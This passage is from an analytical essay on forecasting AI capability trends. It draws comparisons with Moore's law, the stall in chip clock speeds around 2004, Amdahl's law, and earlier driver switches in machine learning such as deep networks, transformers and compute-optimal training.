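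Power and construction limit compute by limiting how large a site developers can build. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. This implies growth of about 2.2-fold a year, well below the fourfold growth in the convergence calculation. Developers can train for longer or across several sites, so the size of the largest site is not a strict limit. But if growth in total compute did slow to 2.2-fold a year, reinforcement learning would need about three years for each tenfold increase in compute after convergence.

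Chip supply may matter more by 2030. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that AI compute is tripling each year, while the number of machines that print chips is growing by only 20%. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar rises 49% a year. If we use that figure as a stand-in for the improvement in each chip, better chips and more machines together increase compute about 1.8-fold a year. To sustain the tripling, AI's share of chipmaking capacity would also have to rise by about 68% a year, taking capacity from phones, games and other products. If AI already used a fifth of the suitable capacity, it would use all of it in just over three years. Compute growth would then fall to 1.8-fold a year, unless manufacturers expanded faster.

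Inference cost looks like a less pressing limit than it did. In January 2026, Wiblin argued that more than half of the gains in 2025 might have come from using more compute on each answer, and that this trend would eventually make AI more expensive than human labour. By July, Wiblin had largely withdrawn the argument. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that AI's cost on METR's tasks stayed at around 3% of the human cost as the tasks grew longer. Even if that share began doubling every year, it would take about five years to reach 100%. This is a single analysis of one set of software tasks, though, so it is weak evidence about work on which agents need many more attempts.

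### Failed predictions about Moore's law

The best-known evidence for trusting an overall trend comes from computer chips. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed the interval to two years. Since then, engineers have repeatedly predicted, often based on sound physics, that some obstacle would end the doubling.

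| Obstacle | When engineers raised it | How chipmakers got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Light is too coarse to print details below about one micrometre | 1980s | Shorter wavelengths, water under the lens, and extreme ultraviolet light from 2019 |
| Flat transistors leak current below about 25 nanometres | 1990s | Transistors with raised fins, on sale from 2012 |
| The insulating layer will be only five atoms thick by 2012 | 1999 | A thicker hafnium-based insulator, from 2007 |

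In 1999, researchers at Bell Labs showed that silicon dioxide, the insulator used in transistors, would stop insulating properly once it was a few atoms thick. The same year, Paul Packan, an Intel engineer, warned in *Science* that several such problems had no known solution. They were right about silicon dioxide, and Intel stopped thinning it at about 1.2 nanometres. But chipmakers switched to a different insulator, and transistor counts kept doubling.

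Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, has 104 billion on each of its two pieces of silicon, so the number per piece doubled every 2.1 years on average. But each piece is more than 60 times as large as the 1971 chip, and the number of transistors per unit area doubled only about every 2.7 years. Chipmakers kept to Moore's schedule partly by making bigger chips.

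These successes came about because a slowing driver changes what people work on. When thinner silicon dioxide no longer helped, finding a better insulator became much more valuable to chip engineers. AI companies respond to the same incentive. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that laboratories facing a cap on pretraining could use the time to find better training methods.

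However, redirecting effort can take many researchers. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in 2020 that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The research workforce had grown by about 7% a year to keep progress steady. Anyone who extrapolates Moore's law therefore also assumes that this growth will continue.

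### Trends that nothing rescued

A trend can also level off, as airliner speeds did. The Douglas DC-3 cruised at about 330 km/h in 1936, and the Boeing 707 at about 900 km/h in 1958. Had speeds kept growing at the same percentage rate, airliners would now cruise at roughly 20,000 km/h. They still cruise at about 900 km/h because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound.

A successor, Concorde, carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as ordinary jets, and the United States had banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. Airlines preferred cheaper seats to faster ones, so manufacturers worked on fuel consumption. Aviation kept improving, but a forecaster who measured its progress by speed would have been wrong for more than sixty years.

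Crewed spaceflight stalled because the effort put into it fell. Astronauts first orbited the Moon in 1968, seven years after the first human spaceflight. NASA's share of US federal spending then dropped from over 4% in 1966 to about 1% in 1975, and after 1972 nobody travelled beyond low Earth orbit for more than fifty years.

Some trends in chips have also stalled. Clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s while transistor counts kept rising. More recently, the memory cells inside processors have almost stopped shrinking, and anyone judging Moore's law by them alone would conclude that it had ended. The manufacturer TSMC used cells of the same size in its 5-nanometre process and in the main version of its 3-nanometre process.

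Using Moore's law as an example also introduces selection bias. People remember it because it lasted, and far fewer have heard of the trends that stopped after ten years. The history of chips shows that engineers can replace one driver after another for half a century, but it doesn't show how often this happens in technology generally.

### Testing the premises

The case for a slowdown in reinforcement learning depended on four premises:

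1. Its compute was growing much faster than total training compute.
2. It could not exceed the total.
3. Its gains came mainly from added compute.
4. Nothing else would make up the difference.

The first was well supported for o1 and o3, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how long that growth lasted. The second is certain. The third is doubtful, because Kaplan attributes most recent capability growth to better algorithms, and experiments by Khatri and colleagues showed that a better training recipe can raise the performance ceiling without more compute. The fourth proved false in 2026. A forecaster could therefore have calculated the convergence correctly and still predicted a slowdown that did not happen.

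The case for the overall trend has four premises as well:

1. The trend has outlasted earlier drivers.
2. It did so because people redirected their effort.
3. That effort will keep growing.
4. A workable successor exists, and buyers will pay for what it improves.

For AI, the first is true, but the evidence comes from only a few switches. Wiblin notes that between 2022 and 2026 people kept predicting that progress would hit a wall, and it never did, but that record is much shorter than the one for chips. The second fits what OpenAI did, since it moved to reinforcement learning when pretraining gave a poor return and then moved back. The third holds for now. Wiblin puts the industry's capital spending in 2026 at about $600 billion, and expects it to need similar yearly revenue to earn a good return. If that revenue does not arrive, AI could stall as crewed spaceflight did, even with promising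 techniques left to try.

On the fourth premise, AI is in a better position than supersonic flight. Customers already pay for more capable models, and renting an H100 cost 50% more in July 2026 than in December 2025, even though newer chips had arrived. But nobody can establish in advance that a successor exists. The fin-shaped transistor worked in laboratories more than a decade before anyone sold it, so the absence of a visible candidate is some evidence that no replacement will come soon. Software techniques can spread much faster, but they still have to work at scale.

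An overall trend can be trusted when several drivers can substitute for one another, the effort behind it is growing steadily, and the measure does not depend on a single driver. The ECI meets these conditions fairly well, because pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can all raise it. Time horizons meet them less well, because they mostly cover tasks that suit reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss is the worst of the three, because it reflects only one driver.

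The claim that a limit will slow overall progress deserves more trust when the limit follows from arithmetic or physics, when it will take effect before a new driver could reach full scale, and above all when it applies to every driver at once. A developer short of good reinforcement learning problems can still improve pretraining, but a shortage of chips slows pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference and the experiments that might lead to a new driver, so shifting effort between them helps little.

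### A rule for weighting by horizon

These points suggest a rule that depends on how far ahead the forecast looks:

- Until the date when the current driver's limit should bind, extend the recent trend.
- After that date, give the limit a weight equal to the chance that no successor has arrived, and give the rest to a longer trend that spans several drivers.
- From the date when a limit shared by all drivers should bind, lower both paths.

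If the hazard rate for a successor to the driver is *λ* a year, the chance that none has arrived by year *h* is e^(−*λh*). The weight on the driver's limit is therefore zero until the driver reaches it, jumps at that point, and then shrinks as there is more time to find a successor.

Suppose the driver reaches its limit after one year and *λ* is 0.3, an invented figure. The ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year in the reasoning era and by about 11 points a year over the whole period since GPT-4. If reinforcement learning stalled without a successor, a pessimistic reading of the older models implies a rise of 6 points a year. The weighted forecast averages over the possible arrival dates of a successor, and the last column shows the limit's weight in the total.

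| Years ahead | Points gained if a successor is ready | Points gained with no successor | Weighted forecast | Weight on the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 14 | – |
| 2 | 25 | 20 | 22 | 64% |
| 5 | 58 | 38 | 49 | 43% |
| 10 | 113 | 68 | 102 | 26% |

The driver's limit lowers the five-year forecast by about 9 points and the ten-year forecast by about 11. The chip shortage lowers both further. If compute supplies half of capability growth and compute growth slows from threefold to 1.8-fold after year three, the trend loses about a quarter of its slope, or 2.6 points a year. That removes another 5 points by year five and 18 by year ten. A forecaster looking two to five years ahead should therefore focus mostly on the current driver and its possible successors, while one looking ten years ahead should study chips, power and investment.

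The weighted figures are averages of quite different futures, and the gap between those futures widens from 5 points at year two to 45 at year ten. It is reasonable to plan around 22 points at year two, but a ten-year plan should work for both 68 and 113, because an outcome near 102 would require a successor to arrive at roughly the average time and be about as strong as earlier drivers. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for policymakers in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They consider trends in compute, investment and scaling informative enough to guide near-term action, but recommend using longer forecasts as scenarios to prepare for.

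## The move from clock speed to multicore processors

Speed mattered more to most computer users than the number of transistors, and for decades much of the increase in speed came from faster clocks. A processor's clock sends out regular pulses, and the chip completes one step of work at each pulse, so a 3 gigahertz (GHz) chip takes three billion steps a second. Around 2004, clock speeds stopped rising. Transistor counts kept growing, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Engineers had often wrongly predicted the end of Moore's law, but an obstacle they had warned about did stop clock speeds from rising.

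### Dennard scaling and leakage

A transistor uses energy whenever it switches, because it has to charge or discharge the wiring around it. The power it draws is proportional to

*P* = *CV*²*f*

where *C* is the capacitance (how much charge each volt requires), *V* is the supply voltage and *f* is the frequency of switching, which rises with the clock speed.

In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when a manufacturer shrinks a transistor in every dimension and lowers its voltage in the same proportion. Each new generation typically reduced a transistor's length and width to 0.7 times their previous values, which halved its area. The table compares this method with two cases in which the voltage stays the same. Each figure is a multiple of the previous generation's value.

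| | Voltage falls with size | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage and clock both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | 0.49 | 1 | 1 |
| Frequency | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Area per transistor | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2.04 | 1.43 |

With Dennard's recipe, a manufacturer could fit twice as many transistors into the same area and run them 43% faster without making the chip hotter. In practice, clocks rose faster than this and chips did get hotter, but falling voltage offset most of the extra power that faster clocks needed. Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis (2025) report in "Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis", the opening chapter of their textbook *Computer Architecture*, that voltages fell from 5 volts to just under 1 volt in 20 years. That alone cut the energy a transistor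 used each time it switched more than 25-fold.

Voltage stopped falling because transistors leak. A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. To switch quickly, it needs a supply voltage well above that threshold, so a designer who lowers the supply has to lower the threshold too. But some current flows even below the threshold, and it grows exponentially as the threshold comes down, by about tenfold for every 80 to 100 millivolts in real chips. Lowering the threshold by 200 millivolts therefore multiplies the leakage by at least 100. The theoretical minimum at room temperature is 60 millivolts for each tenfold increase, and making the transistor smaller doesn't change that.

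Dennard's 1974 paper already mentioned that this leakage would not scale, according to *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a forum post on the history of the stall. The leakage was small while threshold voltages were high, but it later accounted for as much as half of the power used by some high-performance chips. The hafnium-based insulator that Intel adopted in 2007 stopped leakage through the gate itself but did little about this kind.

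Power remained a problem after clock speeds stopped rising. At a fixed voltage, power per unit of area still grows 43% a generation if every transistor is working (last column of the table). Designers can now put more transistors on a chip than they can run at once, so they keep parts of it switched off.

### Intel's change of plan

In February 2002, the stall was not obvious even to people who followed the industry closely. Markoff (2002) reported in the New York Times article *The Increase In Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing* that Intel had run part of a processor at 10 GHz at room temperature. The fastest Pentium 4 on sale ran at 2.2 GHz, and laboratory results of this kind usually preceded products by several years.

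Twenty-seven months later, Intel cancelled its next two single-core processors, Tejas and Jayhawk. It brought its dual-core designs forward by 12 to 18 months, according to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*. The New York Times reported in *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004) that Intel had acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall". IBM's Bernard Meyerson told the paper that "classical scaling is dead".

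An Intel spokesperson told IT World Canada that engineering and manufacturing difficulties had nothing to do with the cancellation, and that the company saw a chance to bring dual-core chips out sooner. Later events make heat the better explanation. In October 2004, Intel also dropped a 4 GHz Pentium (Silicon Semiconductor, *Intel stops the clock race*, 2004), even though that chip would have run only 11% faster than the 3.6 GHz model already on sale. In 2011, the National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* named power as the main reason for the stall.

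The case for two cores follows from the power formula. Within limits, a designer who lowers the clock speed can lower the voltage in proportion, so power falls with the cube of the clock speed. Two cores at 79% of the original speed together use about as much power as one core at full speed, and they can do almost 60% more work. The alternative was to spend the extra transistors on one larger, more elaborate core. In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, an Intel conference paper, Gelsinger (2001) cited a rule of thumb that doubling a core's area multiplies its performance by only about 1.4. He also proposed putting several processors on one chip, so the successor to faster clocks was visible three years before Intel committed to it.

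### Forecasts of chips that never came

Gelsinger's paper also forecast that a chip in 2010 would have one billion transistors, run at 20 to 30 GHz, and perform more than a trillion operations a second. The transistor forecast was very close, since Intel's newest processor around then had 1.17 billion. The clock speed forecast was six to nine times too high. The table compares it with other forecasts, including those in the 2001 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the industry's joint planning document, as reproduced in Kahng (2002).

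| Forecast | Target year | Predicted clock speed | Intel's best chips that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 1989 | 2000 | over 0.25 GHz | 1.5 GHz |
| ITRS, 2001 | 2004 | 4.0 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| ITRS, 2001 | 2007 | 6.7 GHz | about 3 GHz |
| Gelsinger, 2001 | 2010 | 20–30 GHz | 3.3 GHz |

Three years after the 2001 roadmap, its clock-speed forecast was only about 5% too high. A forecaster scoring it then would have concluded that it was working well, but after another three years it was too high by more than a factor of two. The first row helps explain Intel's confidence in 2001. The company's previous long-range forecast, extrapolated from 20 years of data, had been far too cautious.

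Intel's engineers knew about the problem. Gelsinger showed that power consumption would become impossibly high if designs continued as before. IT World Canada's *Intel sees a roadblock ahead* reported his warning that chips would produce more heat for their size than a nuclear reactor by 2010. Intel hoped to solve the problem through engineering. Design & Reuse's *Intel unveils 'building blocks' for 10-GHz processors* describes one attempt, "sleep transistors" to save power, alongside plans to ship 10 to 20 GHz processors by the end of the decade.

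The roadmap's numbers were also targets. ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) explains that companies often tried to reach them ahead of schedule to lead the industry. The roadmap also marked the targets that nobody yet knew how to meet. It is therefore unfair to score the numbers as plain predictions, but outsiders should also have been wary of using them that way. The roadmap cut expected clock growth from about 17% a year to 8% only in its 2007 edition, three years after Intel had changed course. When the forum post's author asked Dennard whether the earlier figures had been wishful thinking, Dennard declined to judge, and added that people who bet against Moore's law had often lost.

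Knowing that a limit existed was therefore much easier than knowing whether someone would get round it. Chemists could fix the insulator leak by replacing the insulator, since many other materials were possible. The threshold leak was harder to avoid because it depended on temperature and affected every transistor of the same basic kind. A forecaster can ask whether a driver's limit comes from one replaceable part or applies to every version of the technology.

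### Three trends separate

Until 2004, transistor counts, clock speeds and the speed of ordinary programs rose together, and people loosely called all of it Moore's law. After that, they stopped rising together. Hennessy and colleagues give the following growth rates for the performance of leading processors on a standard set of programs.

| Period | Clock speed, growth a year | Performance, growth a year |
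|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | under 15% | 25% |
| 1986–2003 | almost 40% | 52% |
| 2003–2011 | nearly flat | 23% |
| 2011–2015 | nearly flat | under 12% |
| 2015–2022 | nearly flat | 9% |

Performance growth slowed in steps as processors reached one limit after another. Power consumption ended the rise in clock speed, and designers were also running out of instructions that a single core could execute at the same time. Adding cores then gave diminishing returns. Finally, transistor counts fell behind Moore's law. Apple's M2 processor of 2022 had 20 billion transistors, 17 times as many as Intel's newest chip had around 2010 but only a fifth of what Moore's law implied. The largest AI chips have stayed closer to Moore's law, partly because they are much bigger.

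The later rates overstate what a single core gained. Since 2007, the fastest scores have come from compilers (programs that translate code for the processor) that automatically spread some of the work over several cores. Bill Dally of Nvidia, which makes graphics processors, had predicted 19% annual growth for single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time. He later put the true figure closer to 5%, according to *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012). The most recent rate is the least settled. The previous edition of the textbook put growth since 2015 at about 3.5% a year, and newer chips have raised that estimate to 9%.

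These rates allow a rough test of top-down and bottom-up forecasting. From 1986 to 2003, performance grew by 52% a year and clock speed by about 40%. Other improvements, mainly doing more work per clock pulse, therefore contributed about 9% a year (1.52/1.40 ≈ 1.09). Suppose that in 2003 one forecaster extends the overall trend, while another correctly predicts that clock speed will stall and assumes that the remaining drivers will keep their old pace.

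| Performance relative to 2003 | Overall trend continues | Clock stalls, nothing replaces it | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 28 times | 2 times | 5 times |
| 2022 | 2,850 times | 5 times | 15 times |

The bottom-up forecast is about three times too low, because designers put more effort into the remaining drivers and introduced multicore processors. The top-down forecast is about 190 times too high by 2022. A slower historical rate would have helped, but even the pre-1986 rate of 25% a year would have implied 69-fold growth. In this case, the limit on one driver was more useful to a forecaster than the overall trend, but only for programs that could not make good use of many cores.

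### Amdahl's law

How much a program gains from extra cores depends on how much of its work can happen at the same time. Suppose it takes one unit of time on one core, and a fraction *p* of that time goes on work that divides evenly between cores. The rest, 1 − *p*, has to run in sequence. On *N* cores, the parallel part takes *p*/*N*, while the sequential part takes as long as before. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new one:

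*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

Under Amdahl's law, if 90% of a task can run in parallel and the chip has 16 cores, the task takes 0.1 + 0.9/16, or about 0.156, of its single-core time, which is a speed-up of 6.4. Even if unlimited cores cut the parallel part to no time, the sequential 10% would remain, so the speed-up can never exceed ten.

| Parallel share of the task | 2 cores | 16 cores | 64 cores | Unlimited cores |
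|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 13.9 | 39 | 100 |

The formula assumes that every core is as fast as the original one. In the earlier example, where two cores shared the power of one, each ran at 79% of the old speed. A fully sequential program would run 21% slower on the new chip. A program would need to be about 41% parallel to run as fast as it did on the old one.

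Throughput, meaning the total work a machine completes, can still grow when many separate jobs are waiting. Hennessy and colleagues compare an 80-core server with a 128-core server. The 128-core server was only 3% faster on a test of how quickly it finished individual programs, but it completed 54% more work on a test that ran many copies at once. A chart of throughput would have shown strong progress while many users saw hardly any.

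Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed task, but people often use extra cores to take on larger ones. A user with 16 cores may do 16 times as much of the parallel work in the same time instead of finishing the original task sooner. In the 90% example, the total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 16, or 14.5 times the original work. Graphics, scientific simulation and neural networks all grew in this way as computers gained more cores.

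### Programmers and graphics processors

The burden of keeping software fast moved from chip designers to programmers. Sutter (2004) warned programmers of this in *The Free Lunch Is Over*, which appeared in print in March 2005. For decades, an old program had run faster on each new computer without anyone changing it. Sutter noted that the trend before 2003 would have brought 10 GHz chips by early 2005, and programmers could no longer wait for them. Additional cores would do almost nothing for most existing applications, because programmers had written them to run one step at a time. Of the three main improvements Sutter expected, only larger on-chip memories would help old programs generally.

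Rewriting software to use several cores is hard because its parts have to share data without interfering with each other. Herb Sutter and James Larus wrote in ACM Queue in 2005 that mainstream developers had been able to ignore parallel programming for 30 years. Sutter estimated that a new software technology usually needs at least seven years before most people can rely on it. The main driver of hardware progress changed in a year or two, but the benefits of multicore processors depended on a much slower change in software.

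Graphics processors gained from the switch because their work was already parallel. They calculate the colours of millions of pixels, and most of those calculations don't depend on each other. In 2007, Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use its graphics chips for other kinds of calculation. By 2008, AMD was selling a graphics processor that could perform a trillion operations a second. This fulfilled Gelsinger's third forecast two years early, though not on the kind of chip he had in mind.

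Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which also divides well between cores. Specialised chips gain further efficiency by using less precise arithmetic. By Hennessy and colleagues' figures, a 32-bit floating-point addition uses about 50 times as much energy as an 8-bit whole-number addition. This gain is limited, because designers can halve the number of bits only a few times before too little information remains. Hennessy and colleagues consider specialisation the only remaining way to improve performance substantially for the same energy and money.

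### How far the comparison with AI goes

In AI, pretraining loss is roughly analogous to clock speed, and the ECI to processor performance. Growth in processor performance fell from 52% a year to 23% when clock speeds stalled, but growth in the ECI sped up when OpenAI's pretraining loss stalled after GPT-4. Both industries had a new driver available when the old one faltered. Multicore processors made up for only part of the slowdown in ordinary programs, while reinforcement learning and longer reasoning more than made up for the stall in pretraining loss on the tasks the ECI covers.

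The two drivers also ran into different problems. Chipmakers could no longer keep lowering voltage to offset the extra power that higher clock speeds required. By the cubic rule, taking a 3.6 GHz chip to 10 GHz would have multiplied its power by about 21, and no later discovery has made that speed practical. Pretraining faced no such barrier in 2024, but spending the next dollar on reinforcement learning had become more worthwhile. Both switches were partly economic, since Intel could also have kept raising clock speeds for a while at greater expense. But better text and methods can keep lowering the cost of reaching a given pretraining loss, whereas no improvement in manufacturing gets an ordinary transistor past the 60-millivolt limit.

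AI users had to adapt much less. They could ask o1 the same question they had asked GPT-4o and often get a better answer, though it took longer and cost more. AI developers did most of the work, building problems, programs to check answers, and training environments. This may be changing as companies give agents longer projects, because managers have to define the work, give the agents access to tools and check the results. If companies take as long to adjust as programmers took to adopt parallel programming, AI's effect on the economy could lag well behind the capability indices.

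The closest resemblance is that both changes favoured some kinds of work over others. Multicore chips favoured work that programmers could divide, and reinforcement learning favours work that a program can check. Epoch AI's finding that progress did not accelerate on WeirdML fits this pattern, as does Naam's finding that OpenAI's and Google's internal work lags behind the benchmarks. The division is less strict in AI, since models still improved on WeirdML at the old rate, while a purely sequential program gains nothing from a second core. Amdahl's law applies directly to projects that mix both kinds of work. If 90% of a research project is checkable and AI does that part 16 times faster, the whole project goes 6.4 times faster. As the remaining tenth comes to take up most of the time, further progress on checkable tasks makes little difference.

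Clock speed never came back as a driver. The leading processors of 2003 and 2022 had the same basic clock speed, 3.2 GHz. A newer chip can reach 5.1 GHz in short bursts, but even those peaks rose only about 2% a year from 2011 to 2022. OpenAI's pretraining loss, by contrast, began falling quickly again about 17 months after the company previewed its first reasoning model. A forecaster who dropped pretraining, as chip engineers rightly dropped clock speed, would have done so just before it recovered. When a driver fades because something else offers better returns, forecasters should still give it some chance of revival, since its returns can change again.

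The move to multicore processors is a better guide to AI hardware than to AI training methods. AI chips face the same voltage limit, so adding transistors now usually means using more power. Hennessy and colleagues note that Intel and Nvidia have announced chips that use nearly 1,000 watts and need liquid cooling. A shortage of electricity would therefore slow every driver of AI progress at once.

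## Earlier switches of driver in machine learning as a base rate

Processor makers lost their main driver once in several decades, so their history is little help in estimating how often AI developers will change theirs. A better starting point is a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in similar past cases. Forecasters call the set of similar cases a reference class. The answer depends heavily on which cases they let in, so it helps to fix the rule before counting. Here, a change counts as a driver switch if:

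- a new technique, or a new way of dividing compute, became the main source of gains in a leading field of AI
- most leading developers in that field adopted it within about three years of a decisive public result
- that result appeared between 2012 and 2026

Four earlier changes count as switches of driver: deep networks in 2012, transformers in 2017, training on more text per parameter in 2022, and reasoning models in 2024. No capability index covers the whole period, so the first example comes from computer vision and the other three from language.

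### From hand-designed features to deep networks

The ImageNet challenge was a yearly contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Every team trained on the same set of about 1.2 million labelled images. The main score was the top-5 error, the share of test images whose right label was not among a program's five guesses.

In the first two years, the winners trained a fairly simple classifier on features that researchers had designed by hand, such as the direction of edges in small patches of an image. In 2012, a University of Toronto team entered AlexNet, a network with 60 million parameters that learned its own features from the raw pixels. The team trained it on graphics processors. The table combines results from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' history of the contest, with later results from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

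| Year | Winning error | Fall since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 47% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 37% over two years |

Extending the 2010–2011 rate of improvement would have predicted an error rate of about 15% in 2017, nearly seven times the actual figure. Two results are weak evidence of a trend, but progress with the old method does seem to have been stalling. The best 2012 entry without a deep network had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner.

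Graphics processors alone didn't produce the jump. In 2011, a University of Amsterdam team used one to train a conventional classifier for the contest's object-locating task, and the team's error in the main task was an unremarkable 31%.

Deep networks took over the ImageNet competition quickly. Nobody entered one in 2010 or 2011, and AlexNet was the only one in 2012, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). The vast majority of entries used one in 2013, and almost all did in 2014. But the technique was older. Researchers had trained similar networks on graphics processors by 2006, and speech recognition laboratories adopted deep learning between 2009 and early 2012, according to Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. They prefer 2010 as the start of the deep learning era. Measured from 2006, the takeover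 lasted seven or eight years.

### Three eras of training compute

Sevilla and colleagues estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems published since 1952 and divided them into three trends.

| Systems | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5 times |
| Ordinary scale | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Exceptionally large | late 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3 times |

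Before 2010, compute grew at about the pace of Moore's law, so researchers mostly relied on better chips for more compute. After that, it grew much faster than chips improved. The faster trend began without a sudden jump in compute, and its slope is nearly the same whether we date its start to 2010 or 2012.

The third trend began with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, when companies started to pay for training runs 10 to 100 times larger than usual. This changed budgets more than technique, so it isn't among the four switches. The trend is also the least certain of the three, because Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the exceptional systems by eye.

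Mixing the two later trends can badly mislead a forecaster. A 2018 OpenAI analysis found that the compute used to train the largest systems was doubling every 3.4 months. The largest at the time was AlphaGo Zero, from late 2017. At that pace, the largest system two and a half years later would have used more than 400 times as much compute, but GPT-3, the largest system of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much. AlphaGo Zero was unusually expensive to train. Rough estimates put its training at $35 million and GPT-3's at $4.6 million.

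These trends did not change detectably when transformers arrived. Compute for ordinary systems doubled every 5.3 months before 2016 and every 5.9 months after, a difference well within the margin of error. A switch of driver can change how much capability a given amount of an input produces without changing how fast that input grows.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary of what it has read. A transformer compares all the tokens in a passage with each other directly, so during training a computer can process them at the same time, which suits graphics processors.

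Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017. OpenAI used it for the first GPT in June 2018 and Google for BERT that October, and within about two years nearly all leading language models were transformers. An earlier study by Sevilla's team found that parameter counts across machine learning doubled every 18 to 24 months, but that the doubling time for language models dropped to between 4 and 8 months at some point from 2016 to 2018.

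Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran the comparison mentioned earlier, in which the transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with compute. They trained small models of both kinds, with up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the lowest loss each design reached for a given amount of compute *C*:

- LSTM: *L* = 1.9 + 39.7/*C*^0.067
- Transformer: *L* = 1.9 + 86.2/*C*^0.093

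The transformer's exponent is larger than the LSTM's, so the proportion of compute it saves grows with scale. To reach the same loss, the LSTM needs compute proportional to the transformer's raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's by 10^0.39, or about 2.4.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that even a transformer with the wrong balance of parameters and training text has an advantage of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels and 352 times at 2023 levels.

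The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The 2023 figure lies about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM experiments, and Epoch AI warns that the way gains depend on scale might change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a combined gain of 3,360 times from all the improvements they could account for up to 2023. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction moves that total to between 485 and 36,000, even when the curves still match the experiments at 10¹⁶ operations.

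When a method's gain depends on scale, it is hard to say when the switch to it happened and how much it contributed. Suppose that transformers were 50 times as efficient as LSTMs when developers adopted them, and 500 times as efficient seven years later purely because training runs had grown. An analyst who measures progress against LSTMs would find methods improving by 39% a year, but one who uses an ordinary transformer as the baseline would find no improvement. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) uses a similar example to argue that some published rates of algorithmic progress are largely an artefact of this kind.

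The transformer's contribution to progress therefore depends on another driver, growth in compute. If that growth slows, the extra savings slow too, and a forecast that adds a fixed rate of algorithmic progress to a slower rate of compute growth will be too high. Scale also makes successors harder to spot, because a researcher who tested a new design only on small models could easily miss an advantage that appears only at larger scale.

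### From larger models to more text

In 2022, the Chinchilla paper corrected Kaplan's rule for dividing compute, which had favoured parameters too heavily over text. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the Chinchilla loss formula was correct and worked out how many times less compute a developer would need after abandoning Kaplan's rule. Their equation gives these savings:

| Compute under Kaplan's rule (operations) | Saving from the better balance |
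|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | none |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 times |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7 times |
| 10²³ | 7.3 times |

The mistake made no difference at the scale of early experiments and mattered only as training runs grew. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the correction took two years partly for this reason and partly because finding the mistake required many large training runs.

The historical saving was probably smaller than the table implies, because developers didn't follow the rule exactly. At Gopher's budget, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 800 billion parameters, but Gopher had 280 billion. The equation also uses the original Chinchilla formula, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. With their version and Gopher's actual proportions, the saving is a factor of only about 1.9.

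Developers had competed mainly on parameter counts, but after the switch they rapidly increased the amount of training text. Meta's first Llama models, released eleven months after the Chinchilla paper, were each trained on at least a trillion tokens, and the smallest used about 150 tokens per parameter. It is much less clear that capability rose faster as a result. The ECI includes too few models from before 2022 to show a break, and its frontier rose slowly over the next two years. This is the weakest of the four cases, and a forecaster could reasonably treat it as an adjustment within pretraining.

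### Neural evaluation in chess

Computer chess has a longer and cleaner record than language models, because engines can play thousands of games against each other. A typical engine's search looks through possible sequences of moves, skipping any that cannot affect the final choice, and its evaluation scores the positions at the end of those sequences. In Stockfish, the leading free engine, experts wrote the evaluation by hand until 2020.

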